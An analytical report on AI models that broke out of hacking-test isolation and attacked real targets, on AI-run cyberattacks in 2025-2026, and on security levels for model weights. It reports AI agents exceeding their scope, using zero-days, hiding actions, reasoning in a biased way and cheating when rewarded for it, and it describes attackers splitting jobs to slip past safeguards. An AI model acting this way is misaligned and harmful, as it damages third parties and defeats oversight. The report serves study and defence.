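| Case | Isolation from the internet | New flaw needed | Did the model know the target was real? | Who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Agents broke it | Yes | Yes | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Missing by mistake | No | Opus 4.7 did; the research model did in the end; Mythos 5 explained the signs away; Opus 4.6 assumed the machines belonged to the exercise | Anthropic, weeks or months later |
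| OpenAI's model in Irregular's tests | Missing by mistake | No | Apparently not | Irregular |
| AISI's test | Deliberately absent | None reported | Unclear | AISI, after three days |
| Government and university sites | Agents got around limits on web access | None reported | Almost certainly | Unclear; Transluce published the evidence |

The Hugging Face intrusion remains the most serious case technically. The agents had to use previously unknown flaws to break out of their isolation, and hundreds of them worked together for days. Willison (2026) called Anthropic's first three incidents similar but "less impressive", which is fair as a judgement of skill but less informative about harm. Opus 4.7 copied data about a real company's users and deleted an account, while OpenAI found no improvement in its agents' test scores from anything they took.

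The government and university cases are the closest to Hugging Face in one respect, because OpenAI had limited those agents' web access and the agents worked around the limits. A simulation can't explain their behaviour either. An agent asked for Australian prescription statistics, for example, was looking for a real agency's data, and nothing in its task called for an attack. These attempts were crude and mostly failed, but they are the strongest evidence that the behaviour isn't confined to hacking tests.

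The last column of the table shows that Hugging Face caught its intruders within days. The other intrusions usually came to light when someone searched old records or outsiders read public logs, and Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

### Were Anthropic's cases operational failures?

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test. The company said the models had been told they were offline and instructed to carry out attacks, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise.

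If the test machines had been offline as intended, none of the four incidents would have happened. A working way to quit might also have prevented some of them. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

The misconfiguration cannot explain why different models behaved differently in the same set-up. Anthropic placed several models at the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package. Mythos 5 held back from publishing in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in all of them. That difference has to come from the models. The exact rates are unreliable because the replays cover only one turn and the models were continuing another model's work, but these limitations are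 unlikely to explain a gap between 23% and 100%.

Anthropic dropped its July position in September. It concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning, which means reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It also said it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

One of Anthropic's decisions probably made Mythos 5 worse. The company trained two versions of the model, only one of which was trained on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. Staff found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving out this training a mistake. In a later experiment that scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8, compared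 with 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic also suggested in July that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would likely have kept Claude off the internet. Its later tests support this only in part. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. In a run of nearly 1,900 actions, an instruction given at the start would soon be much further back than that. AISI's agents had a list of permitted networks and the Hugging Face agents had a clear rule limiting them to one flaw, but both groups exceeded those limits.

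In the AISI test, Mythos 5 coordinated with other agents and tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic says Claude did neither in the company's four incidents, but this is another reassurance that doesn't extend to the AISI test, which Anthropic left out of its September assessment and plans to examine separately.

### Do newer models stay within scope?

Anthropic has since built simulations of the incidents and made them a standard part of its pre-release testing. In one, the model gets a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the stated limits. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. In another simulation, the model is assigned ordinary software or data work that it cannot complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

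| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox during ordinary work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises how much Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5. On ordinary work, both were clearly better than Mythos 5 and the older models. On the hacking exercise, both did worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so their results look good mainly in comparison with Mythos 5's.

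The rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because the AI system running each simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour. The more serious problem is that a simulation the model can recognise can't easily show whether the model would mistake the real world for a simulation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly said that the environment was simulated.

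Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, including a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of its eight production models attacked the imitation Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that rewarded cheating contributed to the July attack. It is stronger evidence than OpenAI had, because the researchers deliberately changed the training and then saw the attack appear.

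### Were the companies seeking publicity?

AI companies can benefit from stories about how powerful their models are, and Bruce Schneier had already called Anthropic's April claims about Mythos Preview a marketing stunt. A sceptic could argue that the companies' admissions that summer were marketing too.

A desire for publicity doesn't explain the events themselves. Poor passwords and a mistaken company name do little to show off a model's skill. AISI has no model to sell, saw Mythos 5 behave worse than Anthropic had reported, and declined interview requests from Scientific American. OpenAI's slow disclosure was the opposite of seeking publicity. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company knew about the wiki for weeks without saying so, and Albanese complained that it had taken three months to tell Australia about the health site.

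The charge is stronger against how Anthropic presented its incidents. Its July report ended by listing four ways they differed from OpenAI's. Two of these, the operational-failure argument and the newest model's decision to stop, have not held up well. But Anthropic itself published the evidence against both, along with the full record of the Mythos 5 run, which a company concerned only with its image would have withheld.

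Nearly all the detailed evidence about these four incidents still comes from Anthropic. In September, the company signed an agreement for METR to investigate them for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published the results by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's one related publication, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the terms let Anthropic veto publication.

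## How does this compare with older concerns about offensive hacking?

The older worry about AI and hacking is that people will use models to help them attack others, whereas nobody wanted the intrusions that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during tests. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. About 560 of these (67.3%) had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of Anthropic's analysis.

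A person with AI-written malware still has to carry out the attack. In November 2025, Anthropic described a campaign in which its model had also carried out most of the attack.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, named it GTG-1002 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them.

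The attackers had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When an operator entered a target, the software split the attack into small technical jobs and handed them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen logins to go further into a network, and the choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, the model spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

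If those times are typical, an operator doing only review could run roughly 18 to 30 such jobs at once. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

The 80 to 90% figure is less informative because Anthropic based it on the volume and pace of activity. By that measure, a model that sends several requests a second will always appear to do nearly everything, and a person's decision to attack a ministry counts for almost nothing. The figure also seems to leave out building the attack software, which people did and which Klein called the hardest part.

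The model often exaggerated its findings, reported logins that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other organisations can search for in their records. Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders couldn't find out whether the same campaign had hit them without these indicators. Jen Easterly, a former head of America's cyber defence agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared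 indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The technology news site The Stack quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report a "marketing stunt".

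The request for evidence was fair, since nobody outside Anthropic could check how much the model had done. The argument about motives is weaker, because a company can also gain publicity from a real attack. Murray stressed that the attackers succeeded against only a few of thirty organisations. But a spy service would probably be pleased with a few break-ins at major technology companies and government agencies, especially if the campaign needed only a few people. Reports from other companies and governments in 2026 have made the main claim much easier to believe.

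### Human-directed attacks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest accounts of later attacks. The September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time the company published indicators of compromise for several cases. All the hackers used Anthropic's less capable models, and the company found no malicious hacking on Mythos or Fable.

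| Attackers | Targets | Mostly the agents' work | Mostly people's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mainly governments, militaries and drone makers in Ukraine and Europe | Sending deceptive emails, rebuilding malware, sorting stolen data | Refining the agents' instructions |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software providers and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Exploring networks, writing scripts, copying data | Setting general goals, demanding payment |
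| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions | Reconnaissance, searching for zero-days | Developing the system, stepping in during some intrusions |
| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Reconnaissance, reviewing code, copying records | Choosing the targets, building the tools with Claude's help |

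In the Russian case, the group's agents worked in a closed loop. They checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if one had, changed and rebuilt it until nothing detected it. People were needed mainly to adjust the process itself. The group's thefts included more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

One ShinyHunters affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic observed that these criminals often did not understand the networks they were in. They named a goal, such as using a particular stolen login, and left the agent to work out the rest.

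The undergraduates' agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, but the group's hands-on intrusions targeted only victims inside China. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw that worked on at least four websites, and also copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

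In all these cases, people still chose the victims. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an operation that went further. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google's analysts believe it was the first attack in which AI ran the whole intrusion without human involvement. When a software maker releases a fix, the system works out what the fix repairs, drafts an exploit and launches it. Victim data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education sites.

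People still built that system, decided to attack and switched it on, so only the intrusion itself was autonomous. It also specialised in newly public flaws, which are easier to exploit than zero-days. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarised earlier findings from Google, which had not yet seen attackers exploit zero-days on live targets fully autonomously.

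AI agents also fail at some attacks. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who chose DeepSeek, a Chinese model, because other providers' safety controls had blocked similar requests. The autonomous attacks could not get past the targets' login checks, while the same person's manual attacks succeeded. But in November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, four of which had succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). These five cases can't give a reliable success rate, because victims are more likely to investigate an attack that worked.

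*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, gives a rough idea of how common such attacks are. By November 17 it listed 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. The AI ran 25 of them by itself and 67 semi-autonomously. In the other 197 it only assisted a person, often in frauds that used faked voices or video. The share of listed attacks that AI ran at least semi-autonomously rose from none of 27 in 2024 to 13 of 80 (16%) in 2025 and 79 of 177 (45%) in 2026.

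These figures count published reports, and an attack by an AI agent is more likely to make the news than an ordinary one. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. The rise from 0 to 45% in two years is probably too large for publicity alone to explain, but agents' true share of attacks could be far lower than 45%.

### Offensive hacking before AI agents

People have worried about software that attacks by itself since at least 1988. That November Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on the early internet. Morris said he had not meant to do damage, but a design mistake made the worm infect the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. A common estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, around a tenth of the internet.

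Governments later built hacking programmes with far more skill and money. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially confirmed this. Its makers used four zero-days and knew the plant's equipment in detail, but it still spread to computers in other countries.

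A state's hacking tools can also leak. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting British hospitals. In June, NotPetya, which started in Ukraine, used the same tool and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw exploited by the tool in March, two months before WannaCry.

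Governments without their own experts can buy hacking tools from private companies. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone and copies its contents. In 2019, attackers used it against about 1,400 WhatsApp users, including journalists and human rights activists.

Finally, criminals adopt tools made for defenders. Security firms use a commercial product called Cobalt Strike to test their clients' defences by imitating an attacker, and criminals have used unlicensed copies for years. In June 2024, an international police operation took down 593 internet addresses linked to such copies.

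Attackers are also adopting AI tools built for security testing, as they did with Cobalt Strike. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intrusions that used such frameworks, and The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers another tool of this type. An AI agent can decide what to do next, whereas Cobalt Strike leaves that decision to its user.

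### What AI agents change

Building Stuxnet required people who understood both software flaws and centrifuges, and few organisations could assemble such a team. AI seems to be making such skills less scarce. Anthropic compared the banned accounts by skill and found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. CyberScoop summarised the company's September findings as showing that state hackers had lost their skill advantage over lone criminals.

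That summary is too strong. Attackers can use many techniques without using them well, and the banned accounts include only the attackers Anthropic caught. Skill still matters, though more of it now goes into organising the agents, which Anthropic concludes is what now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. The undergraduates were hardly novices either, since one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. But once someone publishes a good framework for organising agents, others can download it, so this advantage may not last.

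Hacking now costs less and requires fewer skilled people. NSO charges governments large sums for Pegasus, while a run through AISI's hardest simulated network cost an estimated $50. Some attackers avoid paying for computing by using stolen keys to other people's AI accounts. The French-speaking activist relied entirely on such keys for a month, and ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Defenders, meanwhile, may have to spend more. Learning to detect an attacker's malware used to slow the attacker down, but a group whose agents automatically rebuild the malware recovers much sooner.

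The evidence on speed is mixed. Security firms measure "breakout time", the interval between an attacker's first access and the first move to another machine. OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026) gives the security firm CrowdStrike's average for 2025 as 29 minutes, with some attacks taking seconds. In a later attack on an internet provider, an intruder using CyberStrikeAI planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). That is fast, but CrowdStrike's figures suggest that it is within the range of earlier attacks. In 2003, the Slammer worm spread faster still, infecting about 75,000 machines, most of those vulnerable to it worldwide, within ten minutes.

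AI saves more time in preparing an attack. CyberInsider reports that one criminal took less than six hours to build and launch a large campaign to steal logins, using a group of agents. On October 21, the makers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, though an attacker needs only one working exploit. Google's analysts thought AI had probably written most of the supposed exploits.

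WannaCry hit more victims at once than AI agents will, but a worm tries the same exploit everywhere and stops wherever it fails, while agents can adapt to each target. A Russian-speaking criminal described in Anthropic's September report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, adjusting one basic approach slightly for each. Few human teams could give that many companies individual attention in that time. AI may therefore matter most for attacks on large numbers of medium-sized organisations that each differ a little and used to be too much trouble to attack one by one.

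Identifying who is responsible is also becoming harder. Investigators used to infer a lot from an attacker's skill, since only a few groups could carry out the most complex operations. They also look at working hours. Klein noted that the GTG-1002 operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, which fitted a government office. The undergraduates' agents kept working while their owners were away, so their activity would show no such pattern. If an attack runs on a stolen AI key, investigators may trace it to the key's owner. Google connected the fully automated attack to Russian speakers partly through comments in the code, which anyone could plant.

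AI companies' logs can show things that a victim's records can't, such as what the operator asked for and in what language. This may be why Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, was puzzled that GTG-1002, a group of Chinese state hackers, would use an American company's closely watched model. She suggested that they wanted people to see them. A simpler explanation is that they wanted the best tool and hoped nobody would notice. Hackers can avoid these logs by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, found that autonomous agents left distinct traces during intrusions. Such traces help a defender recognise an agent, but not necessarily identify the person who sent it.

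The clearest difference from older attacks is that nobody chose to attack Hugging Face. Stuxnet, NotPetya and the Morris worm all spread further than their makers needed or wanted, but a person chose to release each of them. Governments try to discourage hackers with sanctions and prosecutions, but when no one decided on an attack, these can only give developers a reason to be more careful.

### Old weaknesses

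Daniel Card's other complaint about the 2025 report was that most organisations still can't prevent bad passwords or patch the servers they know about, and that attackers still beat them with simple scripts. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, which covers break-ins to its customers' systems in the second half of 2025, largely supports him. Attackers got in through flaws in third-party software, most of them already known, in 44.5% of cases and through weak or missing passwords in 27.2%.

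Six months earlier, software flaws had accounted for only 2.9% and weak or missing passwords for 47.1%. Google suggests that attackers are choosing faster and more automated ways in. But its figures cover only part of the activity it saw, and a few widely exploited flaws could cause a swing of that size.

AI-directed attackers exploit the same weaknesses as human hackers. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with compromised logins, and GTG-1002 relied mainly on standard open-source tools. Two-factor authentication and prompt patching would still have stopped many of these attacks.

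"Prompt" now has to mean faster than it once did, however. The surveying firm's contractor checks the systems on weekday mornings. If a fix comes out on Friday evening and agents are using the flaw by Saturday, routine maintenance on Monday will be too late to protect the firm over the weekend.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own source code and test software before releasing it, so they can fix some flaws before attackers exploit them. One fix can also protect every user who installs it.

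Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak are attempts to use these advantages. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected organisations access through Glasswing so they could look for flaws in important software before others had such a model. Through Daybreak, OpenAI gives approved security professionals more of Astra's hacking ability than ordinary customers get.

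Finding flaws has turned out to be easier than dealing with them afterwards. VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks vulnerabilities, looked for Glasswing's results in the public catalogue of known flaws. It found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers, and only one that named Glasswing. Anthropic later published a ledger of what its models had found. When VulnCheck first examined it, the ledger listed 23,019 possible flaws, of which 1,596 had reached the software's maintainers.

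By November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to VulnCheck's count in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the reported flaws therefore had a recorded fix. If the first count dates from June, Anthropic was reporting about 700 flaws a month. At that rate it would need another two years to report the rest, even if its models found nothing new.

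These numbers probably understate Glasswing's value, because maintainers need time to write and test a fix, some of the possible flaws will turn out to be harmless, and companies that use Mythos on their own software may repair it without appearing in the ledger. But repairs are still limited by how fast people can confirm each flaw, contact the maintainers and agree on a publication date, and many of those maintainers are volunteers who did not ask for thousands of reports. A model that is better at finding flaws would therefore mostly add to the backlog.

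Reporters and companies often cite another VulnCheck figure as reassurance, the share of flaws that attackers exploit. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that this share has stayed near 1.4%, while the number of newly recorded flaws passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

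At a steady rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of this year's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of last year's, because the total number of flaws has doubled. The steady percentage suggests that most of the newly found flaws are of little use to attackers, or that attackers can't keep up with them, but it doesn't show that attacks have stayed level. Google's count of exploited zero-days has also risen, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. August could be an outlier, and defenders with AI may simply be noticing more attacks.

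Fixes also create a short-lived danger. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, and the system that Google described does this automatically. Anyone who delays installing the fix is then in more danger than when nobody knew about the flaw. AI-assisted fixing therefore helps companies that update automatically but may, for a while, harm hospitals and small firms that can't.

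The defenders' head start is also limited. By December an open-weight model had matched Anthropic's June model on several of AISI's simulated networks. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) found in October that every leading American provider it tested now restricts attacks by its models. But it also found that GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, could carry out attacks while running unmonitored on a user's own computer. The best Chinese score for carrying out an attack rose from 47 to 70 between the September and October editions, compared with an American high of 86. Restricted models would still look for flaws in compiled software when asked, so the restrictions cover only part of an attacker's work.

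Defenders have also had successes. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google says its discovery may have prevented that. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, had blocked an agent seeking its cloud credentials, but that related attacks had obtained such credentials at two other companies. Hugging Face first noticed its intruders through an AI system that sorted security alerts.

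Defenders may well benefit more than attackers in the long run, because software has a limited number of serious flaws and each can be fixed permanently. That requires developers to fix flaws faster than new code introduces them, and most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger are still unfixed. For the next year or two, attackers will probably benefit more, especially against organisations that are slow to update.

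### A step change or a familiar problem?

Google calls the arrival of unattended attacks a critical inflection point, and the change has been quick. In April 2026, the company said that mass attacks run entirely by agents were not yet widespread (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). Seven months later, Google described a system that started from a published fix and broke in without help. Anthropic had already told security teams in 2025 to assume that "a fundamental change has occurred".

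Some people see this as a familiar problem because the methods are old. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the GTG-1002 attackers had got a model to do anything that nobody else could. The attackers in the 2026 cases mostly guessed or stole passwords, exploited known flaws and used tools that anyone could download. On this view, organisations already know how to defend themselves and should do it faster.

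Both sides can accept nearly all the same facts because they mean different things by a "step change". If it means new techniques, the human-directed attacks show little sign of one, and even the zero-days that agents find are flaws of familiar kinds. There is stronger evidence that far more people can now attack far more targets. One activist carried out a campaign that Anthropic says would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

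I think the second measure matters more. Much of ordinary computer security has assumed that a small surveying firm isn't worth a skilled attacker's time. Such an attacker could always have reached the firm's payroll database without much difficulty, given a week. An agent can now do that work for the price of some computing, or for nothing if it runs on a stolen key.

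## How well must model weights be protected, and against whom?

The criminals in Anthropic's September report used the company's weaker models on its own servers, where Anthropic could monitor and ban them. Someone who stole the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5.2 could run a much stronger model in private for as long as they liked. No theft of a leading developer's weights appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. Outsiders estimate that most developers could keep out ordinary criminals and perhaps organised ones, but none could keep out a leading state that made the theft a priority.

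### Attackers and security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, nearly all of which attackers have already used somewhere, and sorts them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using other people's logins, breaking the access control system, and bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten second copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping and similar ways into isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing staff.

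A developer has to cover all nine, since perfect software won't stop an engineer who takes a bribe.

RAND then described five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matched a security level to each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Size of one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
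| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

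The surveying firm could meet SL1, which requires regular updates, a second proof of identity at login, and limiting each person's access to what their job needs. At SL2, the developer keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them, logs every sensitive use and hires outsiders to test its defences. SL2 doesn't protect against dishonest employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

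At Security Level 3 (SL3), only a few people may work with the weights, and they do so through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person.

At SL4, the developer builds the most critical protections into hardware rather than relying on software. These include a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and confidential computing, in which the chip protects the weights even while the model is running. At SL5, the stored weights are on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

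RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, which is hard to achieve because one administrator's stolen login may open several at once.

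The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each level above. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND presents its lists as estimates of the minimum needed, so a developer could adopt every SL4 measure and still lose its weights to an SL4 attacker.

### Planning for SL5

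The SL5 Task Force has since worked out in more detail what the top level would require. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, physical protection, personnel and supply chains. The controls add to a NIST catalogue that high-security organisations already use. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this doesn't commit either company to the standard.

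The March draft covers only what a developer has to plan years ahead. Rooms that hold the weights need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against stray radio signals, and double-door entrances that admit one authorised person at a time. Adding all this to a finished data centre would be slow and expensive. The standard also calls for AI chips that can keep the weights secret from their host computer and resist physical tampering, which current chips don't fully do. Chips take even longer than building work because a developer can influence a chip's security only while the manufacturer is still designing it. Staff vetting and monitoring also take years to set up, and the Task Force isn't sure that a private company can do them well enough without government help.

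The design centres on the "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines inside one building. Any system that needs direct access to the weights must run there, using only code that staff have tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Hardware limits how much data can leave, so anyone moving a whole model to another enclave must carry it there on encrypted storage. Developers that train a single model across several sites might have to stop doing so.

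The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The draft standard also counts a misaligned model as an insider that might copy itself out, but it has no measures specifically for that case.

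### Research insights

Model weights are harder to steal because the file is very large, but the knowledge of how to train a better model may be a few lines of code or a sentence overheard in conversation. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues) extended RAND's framework to this knowledge, drawing on 20 experts. It lists 44 ways to obtain the knowledge, six of them new, including getting it from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

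Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so a developer can't lock them all in an enclave. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former staff. They worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal information.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing the research so that few people know all of it. RAND again describes five levels of security, which add to the protection of the weights. The first two are ordinary good practice. The fourth bans coding assistants that run on outside computers, restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report some personal relationships. The fifth bans remote work on the protected insights and includes living quarters on site. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas,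 so these rules would interfere with their work.

Whether stolen weights or stolen training methods are more useful depends on the thief. Anyone with enough hardware can use stolen weights immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every later model but only helps someone with the chips, data and engineers to train one. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival that stole a year's worth of improvements could save roughly two-thirds of its computing power. A criminal who wants to break into companies soon needs the weights, but a foreign AI laboratory might prefer the methods. If the laboratory later released an open-weight model built with them, the criminal would benefit too.

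### Does hacking ability raise the required level?

The argument for protecting models like Astra more strongly than earlier ones begins with the fact that a thief gets the model without its safeguards. RAND points out that the thief also needs computers to run the model and some knowledge of its structure, but the weights may reveal the structure, and running a model costs far less than training one.

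Thieves could also use the stolen model for further attacks, including on other AI developers. A leading intelligence agency already has skilled staff and a stock of zero-days, so Astra would mainly let it work faster and against more targets, whereas a criminal gang would gain abilities it had never had. For preventing hacking, keeping the model from criminals therefore matters at least as much as keeping it from the most capable states. But a copy stolen by a state may leak, as the US National Security Agency's hacking tools did in 2017.

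AI arguably makes any fixed set of defences weaker. RAND measures attackers in people, time and money, and agents now do much of the work that people used to do. Anthropic's Jacob Klein estimated that the GTG-1002 espionage campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, which is the size of RAND's SL3 attacker. A run through AISI's hardest simulated network costs about $50, so an SL2 attacker's $10,000 budget would pay for about 200 runs. Defences that met SL3 in 2024 may therefore meet only a lower level now, even if the developer has kept them all in place.

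Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that attackers can adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve them first. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, says the average time from finding a flaw to confirming an exploit for it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. This hurts developers mainly to the extent that they are slow to install fixes.

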